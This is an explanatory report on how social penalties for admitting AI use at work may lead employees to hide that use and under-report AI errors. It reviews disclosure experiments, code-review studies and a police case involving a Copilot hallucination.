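# How social penalties for admitting AI use weaken error reporting and oversight

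## How are admitting AI use and reporting AI errors connected?

People who say that AI helped them with their work often come across as lazier, less competent or less trustworthy than people who did the same work and said nothing about AI. This drop in ratings is the disclosure penalty, which Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, called a social evaluation penalty. Older research, much of it from hospitals and aviation, has repeatedly found that people report fewer mistakes when they expect blame. Together, these findings suggest that people will tell their managers about fewer AI errors where admitting AI use lowers their standing. There is a good deal of evidence for each finding but much less for the link between them.

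The claim concerns a large part of the workforce. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week. The software company Atlassian put the share at 94% in spring 2026 among US knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mostly of handling information. Gallup polls people in every kind of job, which probably explains most of the difference.

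### A false figure in a report

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm is writing a market report for a client. She asks a chatbot how big the market is, gets the answer €4 billion and pastes it in. This is an ordinary way to use AI. Employees who use it turn to it most often for writing, research and problem-solving, according to Gallup's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026). Her manager reads the report, likes it and sends it to the client. A week later the analyst looks for the source of the figure and finds that there isn't one. Official statistics put the market at about half that size, and nobody else has noticed the error.

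If the analyst tells her manager or the client that a chatbot helped with the report, that is *disclosure*. *Concealment* is hiding the chatbot's part or presenting its output as her own work. In practice, concealment can be hard to distinguish from simply not mentioning AI use. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that some workers never raise their AI use because they assume clients can recognise it, even when the clients want to be told. In *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026) count only intentional concealment of meaningful AI help, and they warn against treating even that as deliberate deception in every case. *Exposure* occurs when someone else discovers undisclosed AI use, for example if the client traces the figure to a chatbot before the analyst has said anything.

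She can also tell the firm that the figure is wrong, whether or not she mentions the chatbot. An *error report* is a record, made by someone close to the work, of a mistake or failure, whether or not it did any harm. It might be an entry in an incident log or just an email. If she had looked for the source and replaced the figure before the report went out, the error would have been a *near miss*, one caught before it caused harm. Near misses can easily go unreported because nothing is left to fix. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece for human-resources managers, gives the example of an employee who drafts a performance message with a public AI tool, finds an invented policy detail in the draft, rewrites the message and tells no one.

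Her choice will depend partly on what she expects to happen next. In a *blame culture*, people expect to be punished or lose standing if they admit an error. *Psychological safety* is roughly the opposite, a belief shared across a team that members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. The firm depends on *oversight*, the checking, correcting and tracking by which people find out where their colleagues used AI and whether it failed. A manager who knows that a chatbot supplied the market figures can ask for the sources, but one who doesn't know has to rely on whatever checking he would give to a careful analyst's own research. In the words of the co-worker study, the people who receive such work "need to know what senders are penalized for supplying".

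### The argument in four links

The argument that joins the disclosure penalty to lost error reports has four links:

1. Other people judge those who disclose AI use more harshly than those who did the same work and kept quiet about AI.
2. Expecting this, some workers conceal their AI use.
3. Workers report fewer of the errors in concealed work, or report them without saying that they came from AI.
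4. The organisation's managers then cannot find, count or correct AI failures.

The evidence changes in kind from one link to the next, and it mostly gets thinner.

Experiments support the claim that people are judged more harshly for admitting AI use. In the usual design, people rate identical work, and the researchers tell only some of them that AI helped to make it, so any gap in the ratings must come from the disclosure. Atlassian ran a test of this kind on 961 US knowledge workers in spring 2026, and its participants thought worse of a colleague who mentioned AI. However, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no detectable penalty among professional code reviewers, nearly all of whom used AI to generate code themselves. If this also holds in other trades, there are workplaces where no such penalty discourages people from admitting AI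 use and reporting AI errors.

The evidence on concealment comes from surveys and a small amount of behavioural data. People who hide AI use from their bosses may not be frank with pollsters either, and surveys also struggle to establish motive. Mizrak and colleagues found that consultants in Türkiye who feared looking incompetent were more likely to hide their AI use, but they surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so they could not show that the fear caused the hiding. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when others could observe their use of it, and their performance suffered. This is good evidence that people act on the judgement they expect, but these workers cut back on AI rather than using it in secret.

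Not everyone who faces a penalty for admitting AI use hides it. Atlassian's experiment found such a penalty, yet nearly 80% of workers in a separate Atlassian survey that year said they were entirely open about AI with managers and peers. Some workers who do hide their use have reasons unrelated to looking lazy. According to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), nearly a tenth of UK workers have used AI tools that their employers forbid or would disapprove of, and those workers have more to worry about than their image. Freelancers' next job depends on their last client's rating, and *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that this gives them a particular motive to stay silent.

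The claim that concealing AI use leads to missing error reports rests mostly on inference from other industries. In *Beyond the report*, a study of English-language incident records and interviews from maternity services, staff who feared blame often settled problems informally and left them out of the formal record. In *Understanding Error Culture in Veterinary Medicine*, about one in six veterinary support staff said they actively concealed errors. These findings concern childbirth and animal care, and the mistakes were not made by AI. Applying them to the analyst depends on an argument about penalties. An error report normally has to explain how the error came about, so an honest report would reveal that she had used the chatbot and kept quiet about it for a week. She would face whatever blame the firm attaches to wrong figures, a penalty for disclosing AI use, and some loss of trust for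 her earlier silence. A colleague who had mentioned the chatbot from the start would face only the blame for the wrong figure when it turned out to be false.

How much concealing AI use reduces error reporting depends on how freely people report errors when they have nothing to hide. In an invented example, AI-assisted work contains 100 errors, 40 of them in work where the AI use was concealed. If workers report half of the errors in open work and a tenth of those in concealed work, managers hear of 34 errors, compared with 50 if everyone had been open. But if workers also reported only a tenth of the errors in open work, managers would hear of 10 errors with or without the concealment. In a firm like that, getting people to admit AI use would not improve error reporting, and the firm would need to change how it treats mistakes. People who hide AI use might also check its output more carefully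 because they know that they alone will answer for it, in which case concealed work might contain fewer errors to begin with.

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often. Although this measures people's beliefs rather than the actual error rate, it suggests that an empty incident log is more likely to mean that people aren't reporting errors than that the tools make none.

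Only reasoning and cases support the last link, in which the organisation loses its ability to find and fix AI failures. The reasoning is that nobody can count failures that nobody has recorded. Atlassian's researchers make this point, though their experiment did not test it. One of the cases, from the English police, is close to the analyst's situation.

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham advised against admitting supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a football match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police, whose advice had driven that decision, then gave the group a written report to justify it. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. When members of parliament asked about the match on 1 December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, said that it came from "social media scraping" and not from an AI search. On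 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI at all. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the head of the police inspectorate (Cooke, 2026), reports that he also told the inspectorate that nobody had used AI to prepare the report, but that another interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot and described it as "an AI hallucination". On 12 January Guildford wrote to correct his evidence, more than eleven weeks after the safety group had received the report.

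When Guildford first gave evidence, the error was already public but its source was still hidden, which is the second half of link 3. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not knowingly misled it. It had seen evidence that the Copilot search was unauthorised and that nobody had at first told him about it. It also concluded that people inside the force did know by 6 January, so part of the failure was in passing the information up to the top.

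The case shows how hard it can be for overseers to trace an AI error when the person who used the tool stays silent. It is much weaker evidence that social penalties cause the silence, because an employee who has used a tool without permission has a reason to keep quiet whatever colleagues think of AI. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is investigating an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. As of late August 2026, it had reached no findings.

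### Admitting use and admitting failure

The analyst can tell her manager that she used a chatbot, that the chatbot's figure is false, or both. What he can do depends on what she tells him.

| What she tells him | What he can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; the client goes on using the false figure |
| The figure is wrong, with no mention of the chatbot | Correct the figure, but treat it as a slip of hers and leave her other chatbot figures unchecked |
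| A chatbot helped, with no mention of the false figure | Look harder at the report, and perhaps find the error himself |
| A chatbot supplied a figure that turned out to be false | Correct it, check the rest of the report and warn others who use the same tool |

Mizrak and colleagues describe hidden AI use as a form of workplace silence in which employees withhold information about how they produced the work. Employees who stay silent about an error withhold information about the work itself. The reasons for the two kinds of silence can differ, so a workplace may welcome reports of errors but punish admissions of AI use, or the reverse.

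A firm that is enthusiastic about AI can easily end up punishing reports of AI failures. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, November 2026) reports that employees feel they must show their bosses that they use AI, even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. These employees have no trouble admitting AI use, but it is harder for them to report an AI error, especially after telling the boss how much time the AI saved. The experiments on disclosure did not test this situation. Atlassian found that the laziness stigma nearly vanished in companies that celebrate AI, but all its participants rated the same ordinary email, and none had to judge a colleague who reported an AI mistake.

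A hospital ward might also treat honest mistakes gently but ban chatbots. A nurse there could report a wrong dose without fear as long as she left out the chatbot's role. Her report would help the ward deal with the dose but mislead it about the cause. The magazine UNLEASH advises employers to separate deliberate misuse from good-faith experiments and promptly reported mistakes. An unauthorised search that produces an honest error falls between these categories, so employees will want to know how their own manager would treat it before they say anything. The magazine says they judge this by what happens to the first few people who speak up.

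Much of the writing on AI at work does not separate admitting AI use from reporting AI errors. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a study of AI systems that help rank patients by urgency, defines psychological safety as nurses' sense that they can use, question, override or report concerns about the AI's recommendations without fear of blame. This definition suits a study of whether nurses will accept such a system. But a nurse who feels free to use the system and afraid to report its mistakes could get the same middling score as a nurse with the opposite fear, and the two would leave very different gaps in the hospital's records.

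## Are people who admit using AI judged less competent?

Usually, yes, although the people doing the judging have nearly always been strangers reading a short description.

### What observers think of AI users

Jessica Reif and her colleagues tested separately whether people fear being judged for using AI and whether others do judge them. Dolan reports in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025) that Reif had talked to employees at several organisations who hesitated to use generative AI because of how it would look to others, not because of its output. She and her colleagues then set down their hypotheses and methods and ran four experiments on more than 4,400 people.

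In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary tool for making business dashboards. Those who imagined using AI expected their managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. Both groups imagined using software, so the worry was about AI in particular.

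The second experiment tested whether the worry was justified. The researchers asked 1,215 people to rate employees after reading brief descriptions of them. The employees had received help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. Participants rated those with AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. Anyone who accepts help has done less of the work alone, but participants judged people more harshly when the help came from AI. The researchers wrote 384 versions of the descriptions, varying the employee's age, gender and occupation, and none of these changed the result, although Reif had expected that a 25-year-old might be treated differently from someone over 40.

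In that experiment, the researchers, not the AI users, told participants about the AI help, and participants never saw any work. Code-review experiments come closer to the analyst's situation because every reviewer sees the same code. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI.

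Doctors face a similar penalty. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 US adults three advertisements for invented family doctors. For about half of the participants, the advertisements said that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, and for the rest they said that it never did. Participants who read that the doctors used AI rated them as less competent and less warm. The gap in competence was a little under half a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen participant who had read that the doctors used AI would give a lower competence rating than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the statement had made no difference. As with Reif's employees, the doctor's age, gender and race made no reliable difference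 to the penalty.

That study compared saying "we use AI" with saying "we never use AI". Reis and colleagues chose the second statement so that participants would not have to guess whether a doctor who said nothing used AI. But the analyst's alternative to disclosing AI use is saying nothing, and few people announce that they never use it. A patient who dislikes the idea of AI in medicine might think better than usual of a doctor who rules it out, which would widen the measured gap.

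Reis and colleagues cite an earlier study, Yang and colleagues' *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), in which doctors also saw peers who disclosed AI use as less competent. So the penalty does not come only from lay people, such as patients, who know little about the work.

### What observers do about it

Raters have no financial stake in their answers to a questionnaire, so Reif and colleagues added one in their third experiment. They first had 801 people complete a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and considered candidates who used AI either daily or never, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while managers who frequently used AI tended to prefer the daily users.

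In the fourth experiment, designed to find the reason for the penalty, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who did not use AI themselves were more likely to think the AI users were lazy, and this lowered their view of how well those candidates would fit the job, especially for the manual task. For the digital task the penalty disappeared, and Dolan reports that participants thought the AI users were slightly better suited to it.

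This is good news for some workers, but the participants were judging fitness for a particular task. A manager can think the analyst is the right person to send out five hundred emails and still think she is a bit lazy. It is also unclear whether her report counts as a task that suits a chatbot. Drafting the text does, but the client may have thought he was paying her to find out how big the market is.

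Colleagues can also withdraw their help. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 employees of Chinese firms that had widely adopted AI. Each respondent chose one coworker, rated how much that coworker worked with AI, and later reported how much help they had given that coworker. The more a coworker seemed to work with AI, the less help respondents reported giving. This is one of the few results about people who know each other, but it is only a correlation. The same respondents supplied every answer, and someone who has fallen out with a coworker may see that person as lazy and reliant on AI and also stop helping. Wu and Jiao controlled for relationship quality, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

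They therefore also ran an experiment in which 320 full-time employees read about an invented coworker called Zhang San. In one version he used AI constantly, for reports and data, and in the other he used it only for small tasks such as looking up information. Participants were less willing to help the heavy user, by between half a point and one point on a five-point scale, depending on which of the paper's calculations one uses. Participants saw Zhang San's habits without him admitting to them, so the experiment shows a penalty for visible AI use, not for disclosure.

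To find out why, Wu and Jiao measured two suspicions, that Zhang San used AI out of laziness and that he used it to reduce his responsibility if the results turned out badly. Both were associated with lower willingness to help. Wu and Jiao conclude that the second matters more, but their estimates for the two overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. Both suspicions grew when Zhang San's work and the AI's were so closely interwoven that a colleague could not tell who had done what. The effect on suspected blame-dodging rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 points.

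The suspicion of dodging responsibility matters especially for error reports. If the analyst tells her manager that the false figure came from a chatbot, her explanation is accurate, but it can also sound like an excuse. Wu and Jiao did not include a mistake in their scenario, so we can't tell from their work how much worse an admission of AI use sounds when it comes with an admission of error.

### Telling people and being found out

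*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured trust rather than competence. In its 13 experiments, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not. The researchers' university, the University of Arizona, reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that more than 5,000 people took part and that trust fell by 16 to 20% in some settings.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because a rating scale has no natural zero, so the same drop is a different percentage on a scale that starts at 1 than on one that starts at 0. The breadth of the result is more impressive than its size. *I Use AI at Work*, an article by Schilke and Reimann for the Mexican business school EGADE, lists routine emails, application letters, tax refund estimates, advertising and graphic design among the tasks they tested, and legal analysts and hiring managers among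 the people who judged them.

They also found that the penalty persisted however they framed the disclosure, including when AI was called just a tool, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A firm therefore can't count on a compulsory rule to make admissions harmless, although a rule might still change how many people admit AI use. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but it did not go away.

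People lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes the choice as one between disclosing and risking a backlash, or staying silent and risking something worse. Whether disclosure is the safer policy depends on the chance of getting caught, which the finding does not establish.

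Suppose, hypothetically, that disclosing AI use lowers a manager's trust in the analyst by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 15. If she thinks the chance of exposure is one in five, she loses an average of 3 points by staying silent. Silence is better for her reputation as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. A worker who cares only about her standing therefore has good reason to keep quiet wherever AI use is hard to detect, even if she knows that exposure would be worse than disclosure. The calculation changes for someone who sends work to the same client every week, because the chance of being exposed at some point grows. It also changes once the analyst knows that the figure is false, because a wrong number gives the client a reason to look for its source.

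### Two explanations

In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster on their first three experiments, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) attribute the penalty to the fact that AI reduces the effort and ability a person needs to get a result. An observer who sees a good report made with AI therefore cannot tell how much of it is the analyst's work, and tends to give the analyst less credit.

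Schilke and Reimann argue that AI use breaks the usually unstated expectation that a human does the work. On this view, observers first sense that something is improper and then begin to doubt the worker. They say the worker loses *legitimacy*, the sense that somebody's conduct is appropriate in its setting. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), they divide this loss into three perceptions: the worker's way of working seems untypical, the worker seems less committed to the job, and the work seems less authentic, meaning that it expresses less of the worker's own judgement.

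Reif's fourth experiment supports the first explanation. Perceived laziness accounted for the lower ratings, and the job-fit penalty disappeared when AI was an obviously sensible choice for the task. If using AI is the efficient way to send personalised emails, using it reveals little about a person's character. The results from Zhang San's coworkers also fit this explanation, since they grew more suspicious when they could not see what he had contributed.

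Some of Schilke and Reimann's (2025) results are harder to explain by effort alone. Glessmer (2025), who blogs about teaching, points out that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than an AI system doing the same task by itself. An AI system working alone involves no human effort, so if low effort were the whole problem, the person who at least supervised it should have been trusted more. People seem to hold humans to an expectation that they do not apply to software, roughly as the legitimacy account predicts. Disclosure also lowered trust when observers already knew about the AI involvement, and in that case the admission cannot have told them anything new about effort.

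The 2026 paper was supposed to show, step by step, how the loss of legitimacy works, but it is less convincing. In the first of its two studies, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance, a human-resources manager, who says that she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The study ended there for the 54 people who saw nothing wrong with this. The 76 who found it socially inappropriate then answered questions about why. They complained that the practice was unusual, that she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology", and that it was insincere. But Schilke and Reimann had already supplied these categories in their questions. In one, they defined a kind of appropriateness as being "seen as common practice" and asked how she might have violated it, so it is not very surprising that people said the practice was uncommon.

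In the second study, an experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse. They saw a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker, and half of them also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in that group and 2.81 in the other. The gap is 0.46 standard deviations, close to the competence gap for the doctors. With so few participants, though, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice as large. The people who saw the disclosure also found the director less typical, less committed and less authentic.

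Schilke and Reimann think these perceptions come in order, with untypicality setting off the other two. They acknowledge that their data do not settle this, because they measured the three perceptions and did not vary them one at a time. When they put all three into the same analysis, untypicality had practically no effect of its own on trust. They take this to mean that it works through commitment and authenticity, but it could equally mean that untypicality matters little and that people mainly care whether the director made an effort. Their definition of commitment includes dedication and a sense of responsibility, and their participants described a lack of it in words such as "lazy" and "taking the easy route", so the second explanation largely includes the first.

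A dismissal letter is also an unusual thing to write with a chatbot. Research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, summarised in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, suggests that people criticise AI users far less for practical jobs, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social tasks. Everett says that people who use AI for social tasks are seen as caring less, as well as making no effort. Creative writing also seems to be a sensitive area. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated a piece of writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. Perceived authenticity explained the drop, and several attempts to reduce it failed. However, the participants were rating the text and not its author.

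So effort probably explains most of the loss in perceived competence and diligence, while something closer to a broken norm helps explain the loss of trust, especially in work that people expect to be personal. If the analyst's manager minds the effort she saved, she can tell him how she checked the sources, but if he minds that she used a chatbot at all, that explanation may not help much. The failure of Schilke and Reimann's different framings suggests this. A market report for a client is mostly technical work, so she has some reason for hope.

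The two groups also disagree about familiarity. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, where Reif and colleagues did their research, reports that the bias disappears among people who use AI frequently. Schilke and Reimann, writing for EGADE, found that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use reduced the loss of trust. They also describe a kind of hypocrisy, in which people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves. Part of the disagreement may come from the different questions. Reif's frequent users were choosing whom to hire for a task, and somebody who finds AI useful could well expect an AI user to do it better without trusting that person to work unsupervised. In the medical study, participants under 45 penalised the doctors more than older ones did. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better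 and so are more aware of its faults, but they had not planned this analysis and advise caution about it.

### Could the observers be right?

AI reduces the skill a person needs to produce a decent report, and an observer who knows this would be foolish to ignore it. The drop in ratings is therefore not necessarily unfair, though calling it a penalty suggests that it is.

Suppose half of a group of 100 analysts are skilled. Without AI, 40 of the 50 skilled analysts and 10 of the 50 unskilled ones write a good report, so a manager who receives a good report can be 80% confident that its author is skilled. If 45 of the skilled analysts and 35 of the unskilled ones write a good report with AI, that confidence falls to 56%. The manager can therefore reasonably think less of the author who used AI, even if the two reports are identical.

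This limits what experiments with identical output can establish. They show that a difference in ratings comes from what people think about AI and its users, but not whether those beliefs are accurate. Testing that would require measuring how competent AI users are and comparing the results with the ratings.

The hiring experiment comes closest to testing whether these judgments are accurate, because real people had performed the task and managers earned money for choosing well. The money gave managers a reason to pick the candidates they believed were best. Managers who never used AI tended to choose against daily AI users, while managers who used it often tended to favor them, although both groups were hiring for the same task under the same rules. Daily AI users cannot be both worse and better at a task on average, so at least one group was judging by something other than the candidates'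 real ability.

The defence is also weakened by undisclosed AI use. If 40% of the invented analysts use AI without mentioning it, a good report from an analyst who doesn't mention AI makes it about 68% likely that the analyst is skilled, not 80%. A fair-minded manager would therefore rate silent analysts slightly lower, which would halve the gap between them and those who disclose, from 24 points to 12. The part of any gap beyond 12 points would be a penalty for candour. Nobody has yet measured how much of the real gap is a penalty of this kind, but disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew about the AI use, which suggests that some of it is.

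Lower trust can also be useful. Schilke and Reimann define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, and they asked participants, among other things, whether they would be comfortable giving the director a critical task even if they could not monitor him. A client who learns that an analyst used a chatbot to help with a market report ought to be less comfortable leaving the report unchecked. The problem is that the same reaction can also lower the client's opinion of the analyst, who can avoid both the checking and the lower opinion by saying nothing. Most of these experiments cannot separate a wish to check the work from a low opinion of the worker, because the participants had no work to check.

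### Strangers and scenarios

Almost all of this evidence comes from online participants reading about fictional people. Reif told Dolan that the evaluators in her studies were "simply reporting their first impression upon reading about them", and that she could not say what would happen if someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work started using AI. She thinks the effect might be weaker among people who know each other. Reis and colleagues expect the same for real patients, who have much more information than one line in an advertisement.

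Schilke and Reimann are less reassuring. They accept that they studied only the quick trust people extend to strangers, but they think a single hypothetical admission probably understates the damage, and that higher stakes or repeated AI use would lower trust further. Both views are guesses. A manager who has worked with the analyst for five years knows how carefully she normally works, which might protect her. But he may also feel let down in a way a stranger in an online experiment could not.

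The experiments are also artificial in how conspicuous they make AI use. Participants read a description of a person in which AI is often the only unusual detail. Reis and colleagues excluded 170 of their 1,200 participants for failing questions about what they had read, including whether the advertisement mentioned AI, though keeping them in made virtually no difference. In an office, people who learn that somebody used a chatbot also have deadlines, old favours and the quality of the report itself to consider, so its use may get less attention. The warehouse employees had only a dismissal letter by which to judge their director.

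The evidence is also ageing. Reif had already presented the first three of her experiments on a 2024 poster, and far more people have since used AI at work or watched colleagues use it. Schilke and Reimann themselves expect that once AI use seems routine, it may no longer strike observers as improper, so they may never come to doubt the user's commitment or authenticity. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how workers respond to colleagues whose performance AI has improved, similarly argues that as AI becomes standard practice, knowing who uses it reveals less about anyone, and people begin to judge what their colleagues produce with it.

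## Does the penalty disappear where everyone uses AI?

The penalty seems to have disappeared among software engineers at Microsoft. At a large Chinese technology company, where fewer than half of the engineers had ever tried the in-house AI tool, reviewers rated AI users lower, but nearly all of the drop came from reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves. Both results fit the idea that people stop judging AI users once they use AI themselves. Other explanations also fit, and an experiment by Atlassian suggests that this one is too simple.

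### Two experiments on code review

The 9% drop in competence ratings that Acar and colleagues describe comes from a project by Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu inside the Chinese company. The company had its own coding assistant, which raised productivity by up to 30% in internal tests. It installed the assistant on every engineer's work computer and promoted it for a year. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that only 41% of the 28,698 engineers used it even once in that time.

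Gai's team then showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code, telling each that its author was a man or a woman who had or had not used AI. The average competence rating was 6.80 on an 11-point scale for authors who had worked without AI and 6.18 for those who had used it. Reviewers rated the code itself about equally in both cases, so they were marking down the person. The *effect size* was -0.31. This measure divides the gap by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual ratings, so that researchers can compare experiments that used different scales.

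The effect size was -0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and -0.02 among those who had. Since the overall effect was -0.31, about two-thirds of the reviewers must have been non-adopters. That leaves only about 340 adopters, too few to rule out a modest penalty among them of perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, by Jenna Butler and her colleagues, reports a Microsoft experiment that answers the question more precisely for people who use AI. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Each piece came with a short message that described the change and ended with a statement that AI either had or had not helped to generate the code. The page also showed the author's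 job title, either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). A computer shuffled the authors, labels and code at random for each participant.

The AI sentence had no detectable effect on how participants rated the author's competence or laziness, the quality of the code, or whether they would recommend hiring the author. For competence, the effect size was -0.07. A small study can miss a real effect, so the *confidence interval*, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, matters more than the estimate. On Butler's competence scale, the interval ran from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06, while a penalty as large as Gai's would have been a drop of about 0.28. The two experiments' results therefore conflict, though a small penalty could still exist at Microsoft.

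Reviewers did rate the author as less competent when the job title was junior, and they also rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure. The competence gap was 0.18, on a scale where Gai's penalty would have been 0.28. So the participants were taking more than the code into account.

However, participants could see the title far more easily than the AI sentence. The title stayed in a bar at the top of the screen, and the instructions told participants to expect it. The AI sentence came at the end of a message, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed it. Some clearly had, since 28 of the 238 pieces of written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. People who missed the sentence could not react to it, which would have made any measured penalty smaller. But the results are compatible with a penalty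 of Gai's size among those who noticed the sentence only if fewer than about half of the participants noticed it.

Each Microsoft engineer saw two authors who had used AI and two who had not, whereas each of Gai's reviewers saw only one author. Some of the engineers may therefore have guessed the study's purpose and tried to seem fair. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single firm whose staff are very comfortable with AI, and that they did not register their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which Gai's team did. Most of them also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

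### Do women pay more?

In Gai's experiment, using AI lowered the competence rating by 0.83 points when reviewers thought the author was a woman and by 0.41 when they thought the author was a man. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) reports these as drops of 13% and 6%, and reports a 26% drop when men who did not use AI rated women who did.

In HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'*, Gai says that a male engineer is not penalised, but in her own figures men lost about half as much as women. If the four groups of reviewers were about the same size, the difference between men's and women's losses has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way. That is slightly more than the difference itself, so chance could just about account for it. The result for men who did not use AI is too large to attribute to chance so easily, although it probably comes from fewer than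 200 people.

Outside software, evidence on whether women face a larger penalty than men is mixed. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which people read identical CVs written with AI help. The woman's CV was twice as likely as the man's to raise doubts about competence. One reader wondered whether "Emily" had the skills for the job if she couldn't write her own CV, while another said "James" "just needed a bit of help putting it together". But Reis and colleagues found no reliable difference between male and female doctors, and Reif's team found none between male and female employees.

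Gai's explanation is that the penalty falls hardest on people whose competence colleagues already doubt, such as women in a mostly male trade. That would fit the mixed results, since people may not doubt female family doctors in the same way. If Gai is right, women engineers would also have more reason than men to keep quiet about using AI. In a further survey of 919 engineers at the company, women were slightly more likely than men to expect their managers to think less of their coding if they used AI, but neither group expected it much. The averages were 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men on a seven-point scale.

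Butler and colleagues gave the authors in their experiment gender-neutral names and the same neutral picture, so the experiment could not have detected any penalty for women that remains at Microsoft.

### A penalty among people who nearly all use AI

Atlassian found a large penalty in a population where AI use was already common. Nearly all the US knowledge workers it surveyed in spring 2026 had used AI at work in the past month, and two-thirds used it regularly. A few weeks earlier, it had run an experiment on 961 similar workers. They all read the same email, in which a fictional colleague summarized a business proposal, and a short note on how the colleague had produced it. When the note mentioned AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-profile project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague ten times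 lazier, but that ratio is hard to interpret because, if very few participants called the colleague lazy when the note didn't mention AI, a few dozen more doing so would be enough to multiply the figure by ten.

The colleague's stated reason for using AI made some difference. When the note said AI had saved the colleague time, 45% of participants gave a good rating for effort and 43% would have recommended the colleague. When it said AI had helped to support the team and the client, the figures were 56% and 51%. Both versions still did much worse than saying nothing about AI.

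The participants' own workplaces seemed to matter much more. They rated their team's attitude to AI on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Among those at the "celebrated" end, the laziness penalty almost vanished, and they rated the AI user as more efficient than the colleague who did not mention AI. Atlassian does not say whether the gap in recommendations also closed.

Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI features, ran, analysed and published the research itself. Its advice to managers, to use AI visibly and treat it as a shared tool, suits its business. The design has a separate problem, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about AI use but relied on participants to report whether their own teams celebrated AI. Someone who is keen on AI may both describe their team as keen and think well of a colleague who uses it.

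### Why might the penalty fade?

The simplest explanation is that people familiar with AI know it takes skill and checking, so another person's use of it no longer looks like laziness to them. Gai's adopters fit this explanation, as do the frequent users in Reif's hiring experiment, who tended to prefer candidates who used AI. The arithmetic is also consistent with it. If people who never use AI mark others down by 0.46 standard deviations for using it and everyone else marks them down by 0.02, a workforce like Microsoft's, in which 2.2% never use AI to write code, would show an average penalty of about 0.03. That is too small for Butler's experiment to have detected.

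Atlassian's result counts against this view, because the penalty was steep even though nearly all knowledge workers use AI. The kind of use could matter, though. Microsoft's engineers write code with AI and were judging code, whereas Atlassian's participants may use AI to search for information and still think that people should write their own emails. But Schilke and Reimann, writing for EGADE, report that frequent use of AI did not reduce the loss of trust in their experiments.

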